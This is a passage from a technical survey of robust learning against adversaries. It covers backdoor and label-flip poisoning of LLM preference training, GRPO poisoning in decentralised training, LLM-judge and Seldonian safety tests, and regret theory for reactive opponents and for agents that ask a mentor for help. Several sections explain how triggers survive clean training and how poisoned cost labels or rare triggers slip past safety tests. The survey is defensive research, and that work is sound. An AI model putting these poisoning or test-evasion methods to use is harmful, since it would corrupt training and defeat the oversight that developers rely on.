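|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Falsifying 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to give the attack a success rate above 90% before preference training. Clean preference training brought the rate down to almost zero, but it deactivated the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor came back when some of the preferences were also false. In the fourth row, about 22 false refusals were enough to reduce the number of preferences the attacker needed to flip.

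With PPO, a standard RL algorithm that relies on a reward model, neither flipping 5% of the preferences nor adding false refusals had much effect on its own. Combining them worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger. DPO was easier to poison than RLHF with PPO in these experiments, although the theory for log-linear policies suggests the opposite. The experiments and the theory don't strictly contradict each other, because a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on rare prompts, while the theory concerns the whole policy.

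The evidence for cooperation between separate attackers is weaker. When the two stages used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the one from the later stage dominated if a prompt contained both. Comparisons that split a "budget" between the stages are also loose, because 0.5% of the refusals and 0.5% of the preferences are different numbers of examples.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

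In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had published the May attack, proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It calculates how much each comparison could move the model if someone had flipped it, then removes the $K$ with the largest effect, without trying to find which ones are false. Flipping a comparison doesn't change this number, so the attacker can't use flips to influence which ones are removed. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight.

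For log-linear policies, this limits the damage from any set of up to $K$ flips. With $N$ comparisons, the surviving flips can shift the average push on the model by at most

$$\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest effect among the comparisons that remain. Removing genuine comparisons causes a further error. The designer must also set $K$ at least as high as the true number of flips, or the guarantee no longer applies. Another assumption is that the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference during training.

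In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of the 160,000 comparisons, a level they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data, so lower numbers are better. In the second row, all three methods include an extra penalty for moving away from the reference.

| Attack | All comparisons kept | Most influential removed | Most influential given less weight |
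|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target policy | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

Removal cut the damage by 88% when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that the defence discards, but by only 9% against the targeted attack. In tests with fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack because it discarded useful data.

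These policies were log-linear models with 384 features from a small text encoder, and the tests measured how close they were to the clean policy, not how safe they were. Comparisons between very different responses tend to score highest, and these may well include comparisons between a refusal and dangerous instructions. If so, the defence would discard some of the data used to train the model to be safe. Yang and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear policies but left guarantees for them to future work.

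### Training on answers a program can check

Automatic checkers can supply the rewards for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this makes training essentially immune to preference poisoning, since no outsider supplies any preferences. They refer in particular to GRPO, a widely used method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

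$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, including words that have nothing to do with why it was correct.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploit this in decentralised training, where several computers write answers and share them. A malicious participant submits correct answers with unwanted content in the working. Suppose the attacker wrote three of the twelve answers in a group, and only those three are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the attacker's answers has an advantage of 1.73. If three honest answers are also correct, the advantage falls to 1. The attacker therefore has most influence on questions that the honest models usually get wrong.

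In the experiments, one of four participants was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and training ran for 100 steps with 32 questions per step. The researchers tested four attacks and two defences. In the first defence, each participant checks whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have produced every word of an incoming answer. In the second, a separate language model reads the answer and cancels the answer's reward if it finds anything malicious.

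| Unwanted content | Result without a defence | Plausibility check | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost all honest models' answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| A false equation, 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Worked for about 50 steps, then faded |
| An outside code library | Over 50% success | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

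The plausibility check works only if all participants run the same model. In a separate test with the irrelevant phrase and the false equation, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers, but it also rejected a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions but missed 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. None of the attacks were designed to deceive the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do so.

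The claim of immunity therefore holds only if the developer controls who writes the answers. Every reward in these experiments was accurate by the checker's rules, so a budget that counts false rewards would be zero. The attacker exploited the difference between a correct final answer and an acceptable response. Verifying the final answer more often would not help, because the rest of the response also needs verifying.

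The attack's success also depends on whether participants choose their own questions. If they do, an attacker can supply all the answers in some groups. In that setup, the false-equation attack worked almost as well with a much smaller share of malicious participants. If everyone answers the same questions, honest answers compete with the attacker's in each group, and an attacker with a very small share of the participants failed to insert the phrase.

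### A safety test for language models

The third view would accept some poisoned training and refuse to deploy a model that fails a safety test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian approach to language models. People make two kinds of comparison, one about which response is more helpful and one about which is more harmful. The first trains a reward model and the second trains a cost model. The method then works as follows:

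1. It sets aside some of the prompts for the final test.
2. It trains the language model to maximise reward on the rest, while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of average cost below a threshold.
3. It runs the trained model on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence limit for the average cost.
4. It releases the model if this limit is low enough. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

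With $m$ test prompts, an average cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper limit is

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the threshold is 0, the average is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the limit is about −0.05 and the model passes. With 100 prompts it is about 0.07, and the model fails.

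Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method keeps the chance of releasing an unsafe model below a level the user selects. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability, and that these were often more helpful than models trained with earlier methods.

"Unsafe" here means that the average score from the cost model is too high. If an attacker flips enough harm comparisons to lower the scores by 0.2, a model whose cost should be 0.10 scores −0.10 and passes the test with 1,000 prompts. The test misses this because its statistics, though correct, are computed from the corrupted scores. Comparisons also determine only differences between costs, so someone has to decide by other means what score counts as safe.

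The proof also requires the test prompts to be independent samples from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use. Like the earlier Seldonian tests, this one misses a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data. Even if one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the resulting harm would hardly change the average.

### What the evidence favours

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Zhang and colleagues mention one well-known public case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users led into making racist and misogynistic remarks in 2016. Tay shows that outsiders will try to steer a system that responds to them. It is weaker evidence of poisoned learning, because some of Tay's posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no active decentralised training system that paid its participants.

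For language models, the first view has the best support so far. Clean preference data suppressed a backdoor from an earlier stage, even though nobody had identified the false examples. The harm-based safety test depends on the comparisons behind its cost model, so it needs a trusted source too. Corruption budgets describe log-linear policies well, but they have not yet produced a useful limit for a large network. In decentralised training, the attacker didn't need to falsify any rewards. The case for the first view is still incomplete, because the later stage in these experiments used only clean data. The experiments don't show how much protection would remain if a developer could verify only a tenth of the comparisons.

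An experiment could help settle whether the damage from poisoned preference data depends on the number of false comparisons or on their share of the dataset. It would add 500 false comparisons with a trigger to clean datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons, then train the same model on each. If the share determines the damage, the backdoor should weaken as the dataset grows. If the backdoor works equally well in all three cases, the number matters more than the share, and a limit on the percentage of false data gives little protection.

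The second experiment would compare defences at equal cost. One group would remove influential comparisons, using its best estimate of how many labels were flipped. Another would pay trusted staff to relabel a random sample and use only that sample for the last stage of training. A third would spend the same money on trusted harm labels for a final safety test. New attackers would then train against each defence, and the researchers would measure harmful answers with and without the trigger.

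## What a guarantee means when the opponent reacts

A regret bound compares the learner with a policy it did not follow. If the opponent reacts to the learner, following that policy would also have changed the opponent's behaviour, but most regret bounds leave this change out. How useful such a bound is depends on what the opponent can alter, how long it remembers, and whether the learner can recover from its mistakes.

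### Rewards that would not have happened

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out a flaw in ordinary regret. It compares the learner's total reward with what a fixed action would have earned on the reward sequence that the opponent produced in response to the learner's actual choices. If the learner had played the fixed action instead, the opponent could have reacted differently and produced different rewards.

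They propose policy regret instead. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far. The two measures are

$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T \big[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T \big[r_t(a,\dots,a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]$$

They are equal if the opponent ignores what the learner does. Otherwise they can differ as much as in this game, adapted from Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. A robot chooses between two corridors, and the opponent sets the reward according to the robot's last two trips:

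| Last two trips | This trip | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same corridor | That corridor again | 0.5 |
| Same corridor | The other corridor | 1 |
| Different corridors | Either | 0 |

A robot that alternates between the corridors earns nothing after the first two trips. Its ordinary regret is also zero, because the other corridor would have earned nothing on each later trip either. A robot that always takes the same corridor earns about 500 over 1,000 trips, so the alternating robot has a policy regret of about 500. The steady robot has an ordinary regret of about 500, because the other corridor would have earned 1 on every trip. Ordinary regret therefore ranks the alternating robot above the steady one, even though the steady one earns more.

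A robot that takes each corridor twice in turn also averages 0.5, and on the resulting sequence either fixed corridor would average only 0.375. The robot therefore does well on both measures in the game as Arora and colleagues describe it, although their 2018 paper concludes that no way of playing can.

### When ordinary regret is enough

The flaw doesn't matter if the opponent can only falsify readings and the true rewards and transitions are fixed. The comparison policy would then have earned the same true reward however the opponent reacted, so ordinary regret and policy regret are equal. Bounds in terms of a corruption budget therefore remain meaningful even if the opponent sees everything, provided the opponent stays within the budget and the proof accounts for what the opponent sees.

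The flaw matters once the opponent can also change the true rewards. Di and Gu let an adversary choose these rewards in response to the learner's history, but they measure regret against a fixed action on the same rewards. Their adversary could set every later reward to 0 because of the learner's first action, and the learner would then earn nothing more but have almost no regret.

Defenders of ordinary regret can reply that most opponents want something for themselves, and few want to maximise the learner's regret. The 2018 paper proves that if both players use stable learning algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would have little effect on its choices, and several standard algorithms are stable. If the opponent looks back $m$ rounds, the extra regret is of order $m\sqrt T$.

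But an attacker doesn't have to use such an algorithm. The thief who pretended that both doors were equally valuable did better by sticking to a false pattern than by responding to each patrol. Researchers could test how often this matters in a simulator, where they can measure policy regret directly by restarting a trained attacker and running each fixed policy against a fresh copy. If learners with low ordinary regret also had low policy regret against many such attackers, ordinary regret would be a good enough measure in practice.

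### How long the opponent remembers

No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent with unlimited memory. The proof by Arora and colleagues needs only one decision. Suppose the robot takes the narrow corridor on its first trip with probability 1/2 or more. The opponent blocks both corridors forever if it does, and leaves both clear if it doesn't. The robot has no way to find this out in advance, and no later action helps. With rewards of 0 and 1, its expected policy regret is at least about half the number of trips. (If the robot is more likely to start with the wide corridor, the opponent punishes that choice instead.)

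A less artificial opponent runs its own copy of EXP3, a standard learner for changing rewards. In each round, the opponent sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose that action. With two actions, EXP3 drifts towards choosing each equally often and loses about half a unit per round. A learner that always took the same action would lose far less, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 would soon give that action a low probability, and therefore a low loss.

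Learning becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The method is to repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and give an ordinary learning algorithm only the average result. By the end of the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent has forgotten everything that came before, so the rest of the block shows how it responds to that action alone. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

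$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

For example, with a million rounds, blocks of 100 rounds and $R(J) = \sqrt J$, the bound is about 20,000 if the opponent remembers one round and 110,000 if it remembers ten. In the second case, blocks of about 740 rounds would reduce the bound to about 41,000, but choosing that length requires knowing how many rounds the opponent remembers.

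With the best block length, policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of the usual $\sqrt T$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) found that $T^{2/3}$ is the attainable rate even when the only complication is a cost for switching between actions, which requires a memory of one round. Dekel and colleagues proved a matching lower bound in 2014.

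Blocks are a problem for safety because a learner that tries a dangerous action has to repeat it a hundred times. If it stops early, it avoids some of the harm but loses the guarantee.

Experiments can partly answer whether real attackers have short memories. The Ugandan patrol records suggest that poachers respond to the previous month's patrols, but an automated attacker can easily store every action it has ever seen. Researchers could run two groups of trials that differ only in the policy used for the first 100 episodes. If the attackers' behaviour in the two groups later became indistinguishable, a limited memory would be plausible. However, an attacker that knew about the test could behave as if it had forgotten the early episodes and use its records later.

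### Reactive opponents in tasks with several steps

In a Markov game, two players act in each state, and both actions affect the rewards and the next state. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that a limited memory isn't enough in these games. The table gives their results for $S$ states, $A$ actions for the learner and episodes of $H$ steps.

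| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | At least of order $T$ |
| Limited memory, but its way of reacting can change | At least exponential in $H$ |
| Limited memory and a fixed way of reacting | At least of order $\min\{T, A^{HS}\}$ |
| The same, and reacts similarly to similar policies | Of order $\sqrt T$ is possible |

The third row is bad because the opponent may react to each policy in an unrelated way, so trying one policy reveals nothing about the others, and even a small task can have a quadrillion policies.

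Policy regret also links the last two of the five views. If the opponent always responds with whatever is worst for the learner, the best policy in hindsight is the worst-case plan. If the opponent pursues its own goals, the best policy is the one a leader would commit to in a Stackelberg game.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the good case to learners that see only part of the state. The learner keeps one policy throughout each epoch, doubles the maximum epoch length each time, and ends an epoch early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. Policy regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and the opponent's memory adds only a term of order $mH\log T$. This is better than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for bandits because the opponent reacts in a fixed way that the learner can model. The result also covers opponents with unlimited memory if the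 influence of old episodes fades geometrically.

Arora assumes that a small change in the learner's policy produces only a small change in the opponent's response. A perfectly rational thief breaks this assumption, because moving the guard slightly past the 75% point makes the thief switch doors completely. An error-prone thief whose choices follow quantal response switches gradually, so the theorem suits error-prone attackers better than perfectly rational ones. The theorem also doesn't address poisoned feedback, because the reward is a known function of what the learner observes, and if someone falsifies the observation, the learner's score is based on false data.

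### Why hostile transitions are harder than hostile rewards

A learner can cope with an opponent who changes the rewards in every episode if the transitions stay fixed. A given policy then has the same chance of reaching a given state in every episode, so what the learner observes in one state helps it evaluate every policy that reaches that state. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) cites regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for this case when the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance. Longer episodes make the problem harder, but not exponentially harder.

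If the opponent changes the transitions, the same reasoning fails. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a kind of combination lock. In a simplified version, a robot passes 20 junctions, and the only reward is at the end. The correct turn at each junction never changes. Before each trip, the opponent tosses a coin for each junction to decide whether the correct turn leads to a red room or a green one, and the wrong turn leads to the other colour. After one mistake the robot can't get back on the route, but it still passes through red and green rooms.

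If the colours stayed the same, the robot could map the 40 rooms and would need at most about 80 trips to try both turns in each. With random colours, the rooms it passes through look like coin tosses whether or not it is on the right route. It learns something only from the reward at the end, and there are about a million combinations. Tian and colleagues prove that regret over $K$ episodes is at least of order

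$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}$$

For 20 junctions, this grows in proportion to the number of trips for roughly the first million. The opponent doesn't have to watch the robot, so the difficulty comes from the changing transitions alone.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that the exponential regret disappears if the learner sees all the transition probabilities after each episode. In the example, the robot would find out where every turn would have led. But *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) proves that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also solve learning parity with noise. That task is to find a hidden set of positions in a string of bits. Each example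 is a string labelled odd or even according to the sum of the bits in those positions, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built security schemes on the difficulty of this task. Seeing all the transition probabilities therefore reduces the number of episodes the learner needs, but the computation may still be infeasible.

The best policy may also have to use its memory. Suppose a crate at the first junction means that the opponent has swapped two corridors further on that day. A robot that remembers the crate can choose correctly later, while one that considers only its current location can't. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the best policy with such a memory as their benchmark and prove that the lowest achievable regret is of order

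$$\sqrt{(SA)^H\,T}$$

This bound is sublinear, so learning is possible in principle. But with ten states, two actions and five steps, it guarantees nothing until about 3.2 million episodes, ignoring constants. With 20 steps, that rises to about $10^{26}$ episodes. Even then, the bound covers only ordinary regret, since the comparison policy faces the same transitions as the learner did.

### A few vulnerable steps

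An opponent rarely controls every step of a real system. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a network with one vulnerable router. In their model, the opponent chooses the transitions freely at $\Lambda$ steps of each episode, and the other steps follow a fixed but unknown rule. Losses may change at every step.

Their algorithm separates what stays the same from what the opponent changes. For each policy, it uses how often the robot would reach each later state given a particular outcome at the vulnerable steps. That frequency doesn't depend on the opponent, so the algorithm can optimise it across episodes. The opponent does change the chance of each outcome, and the algorithm treats that chance as part of the changing losses.

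The leading term in the regret is of order

$$H S^{\Lambda}\sqrt{K S A^{\Lambda+1}}$$

With ten states and two actions, each extra vulnerable step multiplies this by about 14. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the comparison policies consider only the current state, the factor falls to about 1.4, although that version of the algorithm takes much more computation.

This result covers a case that corruption budgets handle badly. If an attacker controls one step in every episode, the budget $C$ must grow with the length of the run, so a bound that adds $C$ guarantees nothing. Much like the first view, this result limits which steps the attacker can reach but lets it change them as much as it likes.

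Ideally, the designer knows which steps are vulnerable. Otherwise, the method runs one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of vulnerable steps, which means 190 copies if two of 20 steps are vulnerable and 15,504 if five are. This adds a regret term of order $K^{2/3}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect that a better method exists.

### Settling for the value of the game

Another response to these impossibility results is to use a more modest benchmark, the value of the Markov game, which is the reward the learner can guarantee against the worst opponent. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose total reward over $K$ episodes falls short of this benchmark by about $K^{2/3}$, or 10,000 over a million episodes. The algorithm doesn't need to observe the opponent's actions, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

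Because the value of the game is a fixed number, the opponent's reactions can't distort the comparison. The guarantee holds even if the opponent remembers everything. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for unlimited memory, because an opponent who can block both corridors forever makes the value close to zero.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) argue in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that the benchmark is too weak. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, which is the value of the game. Playing paper throughout would win half the games and draw the rest, and a player who noticed the pattern could do better still. Similarly, if the warehouse robot's opponent always leaves its crate in the wide corridor, the worst-case plan earns 0.5 per trip,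 while taking the narrow corridor earns 1.

Liu and colleagues' learner can do better than the value if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Its regret against the best fixed policy that considers only the current state is then at most of order $\sqrt K$, so its return also stays close to the value or above it. If the learner sees only the opponent's actions, its regret can again be exponential in the length of the episode, even when the opponent uses the same history-dependent policy throughout. An attacker has no reason to reveal its policy, so the $\sqrt K$ guarantee will seldom apply in security.

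The value is the safer benchmark for protection against an unknown and capable attacker. But it can be very low, as it is for a robot that can guarantee its safety only by staying at the dock. A theorem could resolve this by proving that one algorithm never falls far below the value and also has low policy regret whenever the opponent is forgetful and consistent. The algorithm would have to achieve both without knowing which opponent it faced.

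### Traps

An opponent who punishes the first action forever has the same effect as a trap, a state the learner can never leave. Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that assuming the opponent has limited memory serves the same purpose as the common assumption in other work that the environment allows the learner to recover from mistakes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that nearly all regret bounds assume that actions have no lasting effect, that no effect is irreversible, or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. If none of these is true, an attacker needs only one success to do permanent harm. Suppose the robot's sensor detects a stairwell and the attacker suppresses the warning once. The attacker has changed only one reading, but the robot falls and receives no reward from then on.

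Sublinear regret is also the wrong target when a mistake is irreversible, because the total chance of disaster must go to zero, not just the average chance per trip. A robot with a 0.1% chance of being wrecked on each trip has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trips and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

Trial and error alone can't achieve this, so the agent needs some other source of information.

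### Asking for help

In the model used by Plaut and colleagues, that source is a mentor, such as a human driver supervising a robotic vehicle. In each round $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run and its own:

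$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The agent must be able to apply advice to similar situations. If the mentor slows down on a ramp with a load of 78 kilograms, slowing down with 80 kilograms should be almost as safe as what the mentor would do with 80. Formally, if the agent is in situation $x$ and uses the mentor's action from situation $x'$ instead of the mentor's action for $x$, the chance of survival may change by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, for some constant $L$ that the agent doesn't need to know.

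Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their positive result requires the mentor's rule to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning there is a fixed limit on the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a good learner that sees the right answer after every attempt. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help then go to zero as the run gets longer. Unlike most methods that enforce safety limits, this one needs no safe starting policy or restarts.

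Some very simple rules fail this test. Suppose the mentor slows down whenever the load exceeds a certain weight. An opponent can keep choosing loads between the heaviest one known to be safe at full speed and the lightest one known to require slowing down, so the agent never runs out of doubtful cases. The guarantee still covers this rule if the opponent can choose only a reasonably spread-out range of loads, from which one is drawn at random, but not if the opponent can set the exact load.

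Earlier research, including Cohen and Hutter (2020), combined Bayesian inference with asking for help. Plaut and colleagues object that this requires initial beliefs that include the true world, or something close to it, and updates that the agent can feasibly compute. Their method avoids both requirements, but it requires knowing the class that contains the mentor's rule.

Their guarantee also has the flaw of ordinary regret. The agent's past actions may affect which situations it faces, but the guarantee compares the agent with a mentor placed in those same situations. Suppose a thief learns that the robot favours a route past the stairwell and spills oil there. The mentor might have chosen another route and never met any oil, but the theorem guarantees only that the robot handles the oil almost as safely as the mentor would have.

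### If the attacker can reach the helper

The guarantee assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy and that its answers reach the agent unaltered. The agent does nearly as well as whoever answers its questions, so an attacker who consistently replaces the answers becomes the mentor. If the false answers still satisfy the theorem's conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the attacker's policy.

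Occasional false answers may be enough to cause a disaster. The agent asks mainly about unfamiliar situations and applies each answer to similar situations later, so one lie can affect thousands of trips. The risk also depends on how the mentor helps. A mentor who takes the wheel keeps the vehicle safe in that round, even if someone falsifies the record the agent learns from. If the mentor only radios instructions, one false message can send the vehicle over an edge.

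Supporters of this approach can answer that a helper makes the security problem much smaller. The designer has to protect one channel, which the agent uses less and less often, instead of every sensor on every trip. Critics can reply that the agent uses this channel at the most dangerous moments, and that an attacker who controls the situations the agent faces can choose when those moments occur.

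The majority vote of Everitt and colleagues is a partial remedy. If the attacker can corrupt at most $q$ helpers, and the others would all give the same correct answer, the agent can ask $2q+1$ helpers each question over separate channels and take the majority answer. Even with $q = 1$, this triples the number of questions, and the agent also needs a safe way to wait if someone blocks the replies.

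To settle the matter, a theorem would have to bound the total chance of catastrophe when the attacker chooses both the situations and up to $q$ of the answers, and show whether the agent could still ask less and less often. An experiment could test the supporters' claim about how much effort an attack takes by giving several teams the same resources. Half would attack the robot's sensors and half its link to the helper, and the researchers would compare how much effort each team needed to cause the first irreversible accident.
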